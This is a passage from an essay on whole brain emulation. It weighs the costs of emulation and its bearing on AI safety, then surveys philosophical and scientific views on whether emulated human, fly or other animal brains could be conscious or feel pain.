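Deep learning shares emulation's main attraction, because engineers can train a network to perform well without understanding how it does so. In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI, and he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. People still disagree about whether today's systems are on the way to human-level intelligence. But these systems can already write software and long documents, while the best brain emulations can make a simulated body walk toward simulated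 food.

Much of the case for emulation assumed that it would arrive before human-level AI. If human emulation is a few decades away, as Schons expects, and human-level AI takes less than 20 years, emulation will probably come second. Someone who expects AI progress to stall could reasonably disagree.

Emulations would also be expensive to run. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. At 16 bytes each, storing their states would take about 2.7 petabytes. An H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 34,000 of them just to hold one brain. At $2 per processor per hour, that would cost $68,000 an hour. Learning would require more data per synapse, but programmers could save memory by storing numbers less precisely and dropping the weakest synapses. A range of 10,000 to 40,000 processors seems reasonable, though nobody has shown that a brain model would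 still work after those changes.

An hour of emulation on 20,000 processors would cost $40,000, while a senior professional costs about $200 an hour. Even if the emulation worked at five times human speed, its work would cost 40 times as much as the professional's. A current AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for 3 to 9 cents, whereas an emulated person who took three hours at normal speed would cost $120,000. The same 20,000 processors could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

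These figures depend on how much detail the emulation needs. In 1994 Hanson assumed that a brain model would fit in 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. A model that size would fit on about 1,600 H100s, which would cost around $3,100 an hour. Hardware will get cheaper, but that will help other AI as well.

Another way to save money would be to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The network might reproduce the next few seconds of behavior, but it is less likely to capture how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. Collecting the training data could also mean running the emulated person for years. The smaller network would also be a simulation rather than an emulation.

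Emulation is still a possible route to machine intelligence, but it no longer looks like the most likely or cheapest one. It could become important again if development of other AI stalled or governments stopped it.

### AI is making emulation easier

AI has become essential to emulation research. When researchers mapped a cubic millimeter of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or the working lives of several million people. Only automated tools such as PATHFINDER could make such a project possible.

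AI programming tools could also help researchers write and tune simulators. This would probably help less than better tracing, because a faster simulator still needs a brain map and accurate rules for its neurons.

More powerful AI could design experiments and analyze the results, but the physical work would still take time. One plan for scanning a human brain involves cutting it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter and expanding each one. Imaging them all in a year might take 16,000 fast microscopes. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on a mouse, since they couldn't go back to a human brain for anything the scan had missed. Even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, the first human emulation would probably take at least six months, and more likely over a year.

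### Would an emulated human make AI safer?

An emulated human would at least begin with human values, whereas developers have to train values into other AI systems. IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI* reports an argument by Shulman and Salamon that humanity might have better odds of a good outcome if emulation came before artificial general intelligence. People could copy someone they trusted and set the copies to work on making AI safe. They could also try to reach superhuman intelligence by enhancing one person step by step. Schons began studying emulation partly because he hoped it would help make AI share our values, but the speed of AI development has made him less sure of this.

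Much of this hope depends on emulation arriving first. It also depends on the copy being accurate, since errors in its learning rules could change its personality. A trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy as one of a thousand copies, or after editing their own mind. Researchers who want to know what humans value can already ask living people, and language models have learned a lot about human values from human writing.

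Emulation might have more time if governments agreed to halt AI development, though the halt would have to last. Suppose it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and extra funding would make it arrive Δ months sooner. The chance that the funding makes the difference is roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is the chance that the halt survives for about T months and then collapses during the time saved. It is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). If emulation takes 12 months, and spending $100 million on research beforehand saves 0.3 months, the chance is at most 0.9 percent, and 0.3 percent may be more realistic. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that such a halt occurs and emulations would be useful, and that having them in time would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Using the 0.3 percent figure, the $100 million would reduce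 the overall risk by about three in a million. Every input is a guess, and someone who thinks a halt is likely would get a much larger number.

### Could emulation research make AI more dangerous?

Some opponents of emulation research accept that a complete human emulation would be very valuable, but argue that the work leading up to it would do harm. Researchers will first learn to model single neurons accurately, then small circuits, then some of the brain's learning rules, before they can emulate a whole human brain. If these partial results are powerful, AI companies will use them, probably more effectively than the neuroscientists, and if they aren't, a full emulation is still far off.

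AI companies would then have some of what makes brains intelligent without what makes people humane. Kindness may depend on many features of the brain that are hard to copy, and a project could stall before copying them. Filling gaps with machine learning makes the problem worse, because it is easier to train a part to be useful than to make it work as it does in a human. On this view, research that gets between 5 and 95 percent of the way to copying a brain is harmful, and most projects will end up in that range.

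Companies that might use partial results already exist. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish is developing brain-inspired AI that it hopes will use much less power than large language models. The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information.

Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg think this danger may be small. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports their conclusion that emulation research won't necessarily speed up AI much, because it need not depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. Koene works for Carboncopies, which promotes emulation, but their argument can be judged on its merits. Its weakness is that it assumes people can copy a brain with little understanding of how it works, which the fly models only partly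 support. The tools for copying a whole brain would also copy a small piece of cortex, which an AI company could experiment on until it found something useful.

Artificial neural networks began as an idea about brains, but most later advances in deep learning, including the transformer design behind today's language models, came from engineering and mathematics. If neuroscience now accounts for 3 percent of AI progress, and $100 million of emulation research adds 7 percent to a year's relevant neuroscience, that research would speed up AI progress by 0.21 percent (7 percent of 3 percent). Human-level AI would then arrive about 0.8 days sooner for each year it would otherwise take, or about a week sooner over ten years.

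Opponents can answer that neuroscience has contributed little because it hasn't yet uncovered the brain's main algorithms, and that a successful emulation project would change this. This is a fair objection to using the historical rate to predict the effects of a breakthrough. It is a weaker objection to funding a fly or mouse map now, because the most likely result is better neuroscience.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing emulation research openly would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favor open research. But openness would also give AI companies every partial result as soon as it appeared, so someone who fears those results has reason to keep at least the learning rules secret.

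Researchers could also map the brain's wiring without studying its learning rules. Even some opponents of emulation research think wiring maps might do more good than harm. But a human emulation that couldn't learn would behave like a person for perhaps a minute, and a language model can already do much of what the emulation could do in that minute, for a fraction of a cent.

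## Can a brain running on a computer feel anything?

A human emulation could do a lawyer's work whether or not it felt anything, but its moral status depends on whether it can feel. If no program can feel, an emulated human is as incapable of suffering as an emulated fly, however complex the original brain or accurate the copy.

Philosophers mostly discuss this question in terms of consciousness, which means having any experience at all. A program that cannot be conscious cannot be sentient either.

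Functionalists think a mental state such as pain or fear is defined by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes an animal withdraw, protect the wound and avoid the same danger later. A silicon system could in principle be in that state. Computational functionalists go further and say that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts this view with two rivals. Biological naturalists think consciousness needs a living body or brain, while supporters of integrated information theory think it depends on something neither computational nor distinctively biological.

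### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of. He defends the principle of organizational invariance, that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious being has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of functional organization covers a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on outside input, but not what the parts are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

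He starts by assuming the opposite, that a silicon robot with the same organization as you feels nothing simply because it is made of silicon. He then imagines surgeons gradually turning you into that robot.

1. They replace one neuron with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn the chemical and electrical signals that reach it into digital ones, and turn its output back again.
2. They replace a neighboring neuron. The two chips can communicate digitally, so the converters between them can go.
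3. They continue until no neurons are left. Your organization is the same at every stage, so you behave just as you would have done anyway.
4. By assumption, you were conscious at the start and are not conscious at the end. Your consciousness must have either vanished at a single step or faded along the way.

If consciousness vanished at a single step while a brain's neurons were being replaced one by one with chips, swapping one neuron for a chip would switch off a whole field of experience, and swapping it back would switch it on again. Chalmers thinks this would require a sudden jump unlike any in the known laws of nature.

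If consciousness faded as silicon chips gradually replaced a person's neurons, someone halfway through the process would be like the character Chalmers calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game with a headache. He says that the players' uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing, but he experiences only a pale pink and the mildest twinge. He reasons as well as you do, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels and has no way of finding out. Chalmers calls this "fading qualia", qualia being the felt qualities of experience. Chalmers finds it so implausible that he concludes the robot left after every neuron is replaced would probably be conscious.

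A second version, "dancing qualia", is meant to show that the robot's experiences are also the same in kind as yours. Suppose the robot sees blue where you see red. If surgeons replace your brain in ten stages, at least one stage must make a noticeable difference, because ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to a change from red to blue. The surgeons install the silicon circuit for that tenth of your brain next to the original, with a switch between them. Each time they flip the switch, the color you experience as you stare at an apple changes. But your organization stays the same, so you notice nothing. In 1995 Chalmers thought this even harder to believe than Joe's case, but he now considers the fading version stronger, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025).

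Chalmers argues that an unconscious copy is very unlikely in the world as it is. He accepts that one is logically possible, and he doesn't claim to have proved the principle.

### Which premises do critics reject?

The philosopher John Searle rejected the premise that Joe's beliefs would stay the same. He imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace his neurons, and who wants to cry out but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain could be having that horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the thought.

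According to Mogensen, Ned Block rejects the premise that nothing is wrong with Joe, because he thinks Joe's complete failure of introspection is a malfunction. If Chalmers calls Joe healthy only because Joe's functional organization is intact, he is assuming that organization is all that matters. This is a good objection, and a related one is that anyone who distrusts the robot's claim to be conscious has little reason to trust Joe's reports, which come from the same organization.

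Mogensen argues that Joe's consciousness need neither vanish suddenly nor fade as chips replace his neurons. Suppose a conscious experience just is a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, as water just is liquid H₂O. During the replacement, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. Midway through, there is no fact about whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience in its place. So he never mistakes dim experiences for bright ones, and there is no sharp point at which his consciousness disappears. This blocks the gradual-replacement argument only for someone who already finds it plausible that experience is tied to neural tissue. It also means accepting that there may be no fact about whether someone who complains of a headache is in pain.

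Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt the first step, that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Seth collects examples of the difficulty in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain but passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some spikes seem to protect a neuron from harmful by-products of its own metabolism, which makes it hard to separate the neuron's signaling from what it does to stay alive. If silicon parts inevitably behave differently from neurons, the patient's behavior will change too, and an accompanying change in his experience is no longer strange.

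Chalmers can accept all this, because his principle applies only to copies that have the same organization. If silicon can't reproduce that organization, the principle is still true but doesn't apply to any silicon brain.

### What the argument supports

The thought experiment gives every neuron its own chip, whereas an emulation on an ordinary computer uses a few processors that take turns updating stored numbers representing many neurons. Chalmers tries to cover this case too. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's jobs until a single worker does everything and keeps a written record of each neuron's state. He thinks even this system would be conscious if the records affected one another as the neurons did, although the worker would not have the experiences himself. An ordinary computer is much like this last stage. The step to a single worker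 is the least secure part of the argument, because a critic can accept the conclusion for a brain made of separate chips and still deny that one worker preserves the brain's causal organization.

The argument also doesn't directly support the claim that any existing model feels something, because it applies only to copies with the same fine-grained organization as the original brain. The fly models described earlier give every neuron the same constants and leave out peptides, so they don't match a real fly's organization even at the level of neurons. The argument doesn't settle how much of that organization a copy could lose and still feel something.

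The argument is also harder to apply to animals. Joe's case seems absurd because he is a rational person with false beliefs about his own experience. A fly presumably has no beliefs about its experience, so a half-silicon fly could lose its feelings without being mistaken about anything. The argument therefore applies to flies only indirectly. If the material makes no difference in humans, it would be odd for it to make a difference in flies. The argument also assumes that the original brain is conscious, so it can't show whether living flies feel anything.

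### Simulated storms and simulated minds

Searle objected in 1980 that simulating a process does not produce it. He pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench them, and asked why a simulated mind should be different.

Searle argued that simulating a brain would not be enough to produce understanding. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, in which every connection matches a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. The system produces the right answers to questions in Chinese, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand a word. He said that such a model copies the formal pattern of the neurons' firing but leaves out the brain's causal powers, by which he meant its ability to produce a mind. He never explained which features of neurons give them that ability.

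Simulated rain makes nothing wet, but a reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. An accurate simulation of a brain would have feelings if feeling is like addition, but not if it is like wetness, and the rain example doesn't show which it is.

Kanai and Ma (2026) make this reply more exact in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They accept that a machine doesn't become conscious just because an observer can interpret its states as a brain's. With enough ingenuity, an observer could interpret a bucket of water that way. They require the machine's states to be real divisions in the machine that affect one another as the brain's states do, a condition they call intrinsic realization. A machine can meet this condition without duplicating the brain's chemistry.

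They illustrate it with a system of two variables, x and y, that can each be 0 or 1. At every step, x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1. An outsider sees only x. If both start at 0 and the input is a single 1 followed by 0s, the visible output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A machine with two physical registers can produce this output, and so can a table that lists the right output for every possible series of inputs. But if you set y to 0 in the two-register machine after the first step, every later output is 0. You can't do the same to the table because it contains no y.

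Kanai and Ma can therefore say that a table of canned responses lacks something a brain has, even if its behavior is perfect. An emulation is more like the two-register machine, because if you change the stored voltage of one simulated neuron, the others respond.

They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organization, any machine that has it is conscious. They don't claim that any current machine has it, and they accept that the conclusion fails if consciousness depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields. But they show that "it's only a simulation" is not a sufficient objection. A critic has to say what the simulation is missing, and Searle's term "causal powers" names the missing thing without describing it.

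### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT), which describes what a computer is missing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires a conscious system to have causal power over itself, and to have it as a whole, beyond the power its parts have separately.

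A quantity called φ (phi) measures this. Roughly, you divide the system into parts, ignore the influence of one part on another, and see how much that changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future. φ is the size of that change for the division that makes the least difference. If some division makes no difference, φ is 0 and the system is not a single conscious thing. A system whose signals all run one way has a φ of 0, because its later parts never affect its earlier ones.

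The calculation applies to physical parts, such as neurons or transistors, not to what a program represents. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, whose gravity doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer itself is real, but each part of a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others, so they suspect the computer breaks up into many tiny systems with low values of φ.

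Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared a small system of logic gates with a basic computer programmed to simulate it. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the small system has four gates, and the computer needs 117 to reproduce everything those four do. The four gates form a single integrated system, whereas the computer as a whole has a φ of 0. Some small groups of the computer's gates form integrated systems, but their structure would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

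Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate human behavior, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences. If they are right, an emulated human on an ordinary computer feels no more than an emulated worm does. But nobody can calculate φ for a real computer, which has billions of transistors, so their claim about real computers is an extrapolation from the machines' general design.

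Functionalists object that IIT makes consciousness irrelevant to anything a system does. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) compares two systems. The first has three gates that feed back into one another, and its φ is above 0. In the second, signals run only one way, so its φ is 0, yet it goes through the same sequence of states under different labels. By Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, the second system is a perfect emulation of the first, because their update rules match once the states are relabeled. A person and an unconscious twin related in this way would both insist that they were conscious, and no test of their behavior could show which one was right. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) makes a similar objection using gradual neuron replacement.

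Supporters of IIT accept that systems can behave identically yet differ in consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems that behave identically but differ in integration. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so what a system does can't settle whether it is conscious. Searle objected to the theory on the grounds that information exists only for an observer. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) gives Koch and Tononi's reply that integrated information consists of differences that matter to the system itself.

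Integrated information theory (IIT) offers an account of what a simulation lacks, but its supporters and functionalists disagree about which causes count. In a running emulation, transistors affect one another, and so do the stored voltages of the simulated neurons. Functionalists think the relations between the stored voltages can be enough for experience, while supporters of IIT think only the physical units count. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the dispute.

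### Is consciousness a property of life?

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living systems can be conscious. In his view, some living systems may not be conscious, and life need not be based on carbon. *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* quotes his view that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation".

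Much of Seth's case is that brains are less like computers than people assume. Engineers design computers so that software works the same way on different machines. Evolution had no reason to keep a brain's "software" separate from its cells, and Seth sees no sharp line between them. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation depends on a similar separation of scales, which they hoped brains would have. Seth thinks researchers may be able to test for this separation by measuring whether activity at one level predicts what happens next as accurately as a description that includes all the finer details.

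Another difference is that a standard computation depends only on the order of its steps, not on how long they take. If an accurate emulation ran as slowly as today's largest brain simulations, a functionalist would expect any feelings it had to unfold slowly too. Seth suggests that exact timing may be one of the things in a brain that computation leaves out. Chalmers concedes that speed is a small loophole in the dancing qualia argument, since nobody could switch a much slower circuit into a working brain. But he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what an experience was like.

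Seth also borrows the argument that brains are probably too energy-efficient to work like computers, which spend energy correcting errors so that a program gives the same result on any machine. If brains compute at all, their computations may be "mortal", meaning that they can't be separated from the particular tissue that performs them. This is a good reason to think that brains don't run portable software, but a weaker reason to think that an emulation must fail, because an emulation only needs to match the brain to within the brain's own noise.

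Metabolism is the most distinctive part of the view. A neuron constantly repairs itself and renews the conditions for its own survival. A program can simulate this process, but running the program doesn't keep the computer in existence.

A functionalist can reply that if metabolism affects how neurons signal, modelers can include it, as level 6 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale already would. If it doesn't, removing it would change nothing that a person said or believed, as in Joe's case. Seth answers that a digital model of continuous processes is only approximate, and that we learn little about the real world by "just imagining" a perfect copy that may be impossible to build. That is a fair criticism of the thought experiment, but he would still need to explain why a very small inaccuracy should remove feeling altogether, when living brains vary all the time and stay conscious.

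Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, engineers could build some of them into machines that are not alive. Seth says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, argues in *AIs are not people* (2026) that nothing controlled by a program can be conscious, because programs can be copied, reset and replayed exactly. A living thing, by contrast, organizes itself and changes irreversibly. It also has a history, which Belrose thinks can distinguish real consciousness from fake, just as it distinguishes a real banknote from a perfect forgery.

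The banknote comparison is weak, because a note's value depends on what people agree to accept, while a headache hurts regardless of what people agree on. The point about copying isn't much stronger. If a surgeon could restore your brain to exactly yesterday's state, that wouldn't show you felt nothing yesterday. Belrose also warns that giving AI systems rights could lead to them replacing humans. That may be a reason for caution about rights, but it isn't evidence about what AI systems feel.

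### Would brain-like hardware change the answer?

Functionalists hold that hardware matters only because it determines whether a machine can run a given functional organization. On this view, an accurate fly emulation would have the same feelings on a laptop as on a chip built like a fly's brain.

According to integrated information theory (IIT), whether an emulation feels anything depends on the hardware it runs on. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure were close enough to that of a natural brain. Suppose a laboratory runs one fly emulation on an ordinary processor and another on a chip with a separate circuit for each neuron, physically wired like the fly's brain. The two emulations would behave identically, but according to IIT only the second could feel anything.

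Under integrated information theory (IIT), "neuromorphic" hardware, which resembles a nervous system, isn't necessarily conscious, because many neuromorphic chips use one circuit to update many neurons in turn, as an ordinary processor does. The theory also doesn't require a conscious machine to copy a brain. According to *AI and Consciousness*, IIT implies that engineers could design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness.

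Seth thinks machine consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. Analog circuits, for example, tie a function more closely to its material. Seth describes work by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modeled on evolution to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits depended on where their components were relative to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Such a circuit can't be relied on to work when copied to another chip. But it has no metabolism, so it would satisfy only part of Seth's view. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that he leaves room for artificial systems that are "in some relevant sense alive".

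Searle accepted that machines could be conscious, since he thought the brain was a conscious machine. He thought an artificial brain would need causal powers equal to a real brain's to be conscious, but without an account of those powers, nobody can say which chips would have them. Belrose would deny that any chip running a stored copy of a brain is conscious, however brain-like its circuits, because the chip would still be running a program.

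### What each view implies for a fly and a human

Which animal was copied, and how accurately, matters only if something like functionalism is true. Some functionalists would add further conditions, such as a cortex or an ability to monitor one's own mental states. The other views all give different reasons to doubt that an emulation on an ordinary computer could feel anything, and someone who gives each of them some credence should think it quite possible that such emulations feel nothing. But no one can be sure of that without being sure that functionalism is false, and none of these critics has shown that it is.

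In this table, a perfect copy is one with the same fine-grained organization as the original, running on an ordinary digital computer.

| Position | Perfect copy of a fly | Perfect copy of a human |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, as in Chalmers | Feels whatever the living fly would feel, which may be nothing | Has the same experiences as the original would, including pain |
| Searle | Feels nothing, because running a program is not enough | Feels nothing, even if it describes its feelings convincingly |
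| Integrated information theory, as in Findlay and colleagues | Has no fly-like experience; at most, small parts of the hardware have trivial ones | Has no human-like experience, for the same reason |
| Biological naturalism, as in Seth | Unlikely to feel anything, because it is not alive | Unlikely to feel anything, however human it seems |
| Irreversible, self-organizing life, as in Belrose | Feels nothing | Feels nothing, and is not a person |

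## Is feeling confined to primate-like brains?

A functionalist expects a perfect copy of a fly to feel whatever the living fly feels. If living flies feel nothing, neither does the copy. Someone who thinks a simulated brain won't matter until it reaches "primate level" could mean any of these:

- Only primate-like brains can feel anything. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls comes closest to holding this view.
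- Simpler animals may feel pain, but their pain doesn't count morally because they aren't aware of themselves. Some philosophers who tie moral status to personhood, following Immanuel Kant, hold versions of this.
- Simpler animals may feel pain and their pain may count, but only in primates is the evidence good enough to act on. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's doubts about animal experience lend this some support, though they extend to primates too.

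An experiment on bees could weaken the claim about brains, but it couldn't settle the claim about self-awareness, because that claim is about what matters morally, not what animals feel.

### Thoughts about thoughts

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as being in that state. On this view, a brain can register red without being aware of doing so. The visual cortex responds even to images shown too briefly for people to notice. When people can report what they saw, parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also become active.

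Rolls (2004) sets a stricter requirement in *A Higher Order Syntactic Thought (HOST) Theory of Consciousness*, arguing that the higher-order state has to be a thought with syntax, meaning parts arranged in a definite structure, like words in a sentence. He thinks such thoughts evolved for correcting plans. If a plan with five steps fails, the failure alone doesn't show which step was wrong, but an animal that can think about its own reasoning can find the faulty step. Rolls suggests that it feels like something to be a system that does this. He still defended the theory in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* (2020).

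In *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, Weir puts Rolls at one extreme of scientific opinion because Rolls attributes sentience only to organisms with distinctively primate brain mechanisms. The main one is the granular prefrontal cortex, named after a layer of small, densely packed cells that rodents lack in this region. If Rolls is right, mice and flies can avoid heat, learn from it and nurse a burn without feeling anything.

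The theory fits the fact that human brains do a lot of unconscious processing, but it is hard to draw the line for feeling at primates. If the theory strictly requires language-like thoughts about thoughts, it may exclude human babies and all nonhuman animals. If Rolls relaxed the requirement to include babies, he would need a simpler kind of self-monitoring, which other mammals might also have.

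Brain damage also challenges theories that locate self-awareness in a few frontal regions. Scientific American describes a patient known as Roger, who has damage to the insular cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. Roger could still tell when he was fully in control of an action and when something else was interfering. The researchers who tested him concluded that these regions cannot by themselves account for self-awareness. This doesn't refute Rolls's theory, which could rely on other parts of the prefrontal cortex.

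### Does pain need a cortex?

On a less demanding theory, feeling requires a cortex or something that works like one. Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, starts by distinguishing pain from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli without any feeling. People with a complete spinal cord injury still pull their foot away from a harmful stimulus, although they feel nothing there. After researchers remove their forebrains, fish still flee from nets and electric shocks about as nimbly as intact fish.

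Key also cites an experiment in which researchers injected rats' paws with formalin, an irritant. Rats with the forebrain disconnected from the brainstem still licked and shook the paw, but morphine reduced these responses only in rats with the connection intact. Key concludes that the drug works on a feeling that arises in the forebrain. He adds that fish with amputated tail fins keep swimming against a current, whereas an animal in pain should protect the injured part.

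He then lists what a vertebrate brain needs in order to feel: separate sensory regions, orderly maps of the body and the visual field, layers, columns of cells that work as units, and strong connections within and between regions, or structures equivalent to these. Part of his evidence is that people lose awareness of what they were shown when a magnetic pulse disrupts the signals returning from higher visual areas to the primary visual cortex. Fish lack most of these features, but Key thinks mammals and birds have them, because regions of a bird's brain act like the layers of a mammal's cortex. His criteria therefore extend well beyond primates, and a faithful copy of a mouse brain would meet them, though a copy of a fish brain would not.

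Seth (2016), in *Why fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out*, objects that other animals may produce consciousness by different means from ours. So Seth, a biological naturalist who doubts that emulations can feel, is quite willing to believe that fish do. Even Derbyshire (2016), who sides with Key, allows in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain* that circuits below the cortex might support an immediate, raw "pain" in fish. He thinks the cortex is clearly necessary only for pain that the animal explicitly knows it is feeling. Raw pain would be enough for sentience. By one critic's count, only three of 34 expert commentaries on a later version of Key's argument supported it.

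Key shows that escape behavior is poor evidence of pain, since fish still show it after losing their forebrains. But it doesn't follow that intact fish feel nothing. Fish without forebrains learn to avoid shocks more slowly, so the forebrain contributes something to how a fish deals with harm, and the experiments Key cites don't show whether that contribution includes feeling.

### Children born without a cortex

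The strongest challenge to cortical theories comes from human patients. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, revives a proposal by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who drew on about 750 operations for epilepsy. They removed large pieces of cortex under local anesthetic while talking to their patients, who stayed conscious throughout. Even patients who lost a whole hemisphere remained conscious, though they lost certain abilities.

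Merker thinks the upper brainstem makes experience possible. It selects the animal's next action by combining information about where things are, what the animal needs and what its body is doing. The cortex supplies much richer information for this process, but on his account the process is older than the cortex and can run without it.

Children with hydranencephaly offer a test because they lose most of their cerebral hemispheres before birth, often from a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have routinely classified them as vegetative, but a team led by Alan Shewmon examined four of them at home in 1999 and judged all four to be conscious. Merker read more than 26,000 emails from a support group for families of children with the condition, then spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of video. The children smiled, laughed and cried in appropriate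 situations, and preferred particular toys, tunes and people. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise, which they had apparently learned to do.

Most of the children had some cortex left, which might explain their behavior. Merker replies that the surviving tissue does not match their abilities. The children generally hear better than they see, even though some visual cortex often remains and auditory cortex rarely does. He also cites a girl described in 1926 who smiled although she had no brain tissue above the thalamus, a relay structure beneath the cortex.

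Parents know their children well but are hardly neutral observers, and a smile could be a reflex, just as a fish's escape could be. Aleman (2014), working with Merker, later surveyed 108 caregivers and found that long survival is common, but more reports from caregivers don't resolve these doubts. Adults who suffer massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually end up in a vegetative state. Merker attributes this to the disruption of brainstem mechanisms that normally depend on input from the cortex. A cortical theorist has the simpler explanation that these patients have lost the organ of consciousness. Merker's evidence is good enough that nobody should be certain a cortex is necessary for consciousness, but it doesn't prove that the brainstem is sufficient.

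### Do insects have an equivalent?

A fly has neither a cortex nor a vertebrate brainstem. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that it has structures that do the brainstem's job. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, sets out the steps of their argument in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*:

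1. In vertebrates, midbrain structures such as the superior colliculus combine information from the senses into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings.
2. That model is enough for experience, if Merker is right.
3. The insect brain builds a similar model, partly in a region called the central complex.
4. So insects probably have experiences too.

The argument depends on Merker's theory. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021), Key and two colleagues argue that the theory fails experimental tests, including removal of the superior colliculus. They think a brain feels a stimulus only if it predicts and monitors its own processing of that stimulus, and that the fruit fly's brain lacks the connections to do this. The objection is useful because the complete fly connectomes described earlier should let researchers check whether those connections exist, although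 its proponents would also have to show that feeling requires them.

Another critic accepts that a bee must model its own body and surroundings to forage, but sees no reason to call this consciousness. Some robots also map a room and track their position in it, and few people think these robots feel anything. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, accepts that bees navigate impressively with about a million neurons, but finds no convincing evidence that they model cause and effect. Barron and Klein can reply that experience might not require causal reasoning, but they still need to explain what separates an insect's model from a robot's.

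### The evidence from flies and bees

Other researchers avoid committing themselves to a theory and look for several signs of pain at once. In 2021 a team led by Birch proposed eight criteria for judging whether an animal may be sentient:

1. It has nociceptors, sensory neurons that detect harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
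4. Painkillers, or similar chemicals from its own body, change its response to harm.
5. It weighs avoiding harm against other goals, such as food.
6. It protects or tends an injured part of its body.
7. It learns to associate harm with other things, which takes more than getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. It values painkillers when it is injured.

*Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) explains that each criterion an animal meets makes pain more likely. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects, using more than 300 studies. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six criteria, as did adult cockroaches and termites, which the review calls "strong evidence for pain". Adults of most of the other orders, including the one that contains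 bees and ants, met three or four. According to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*, flies scored higher than some animals that British law already recognizes as sentient.

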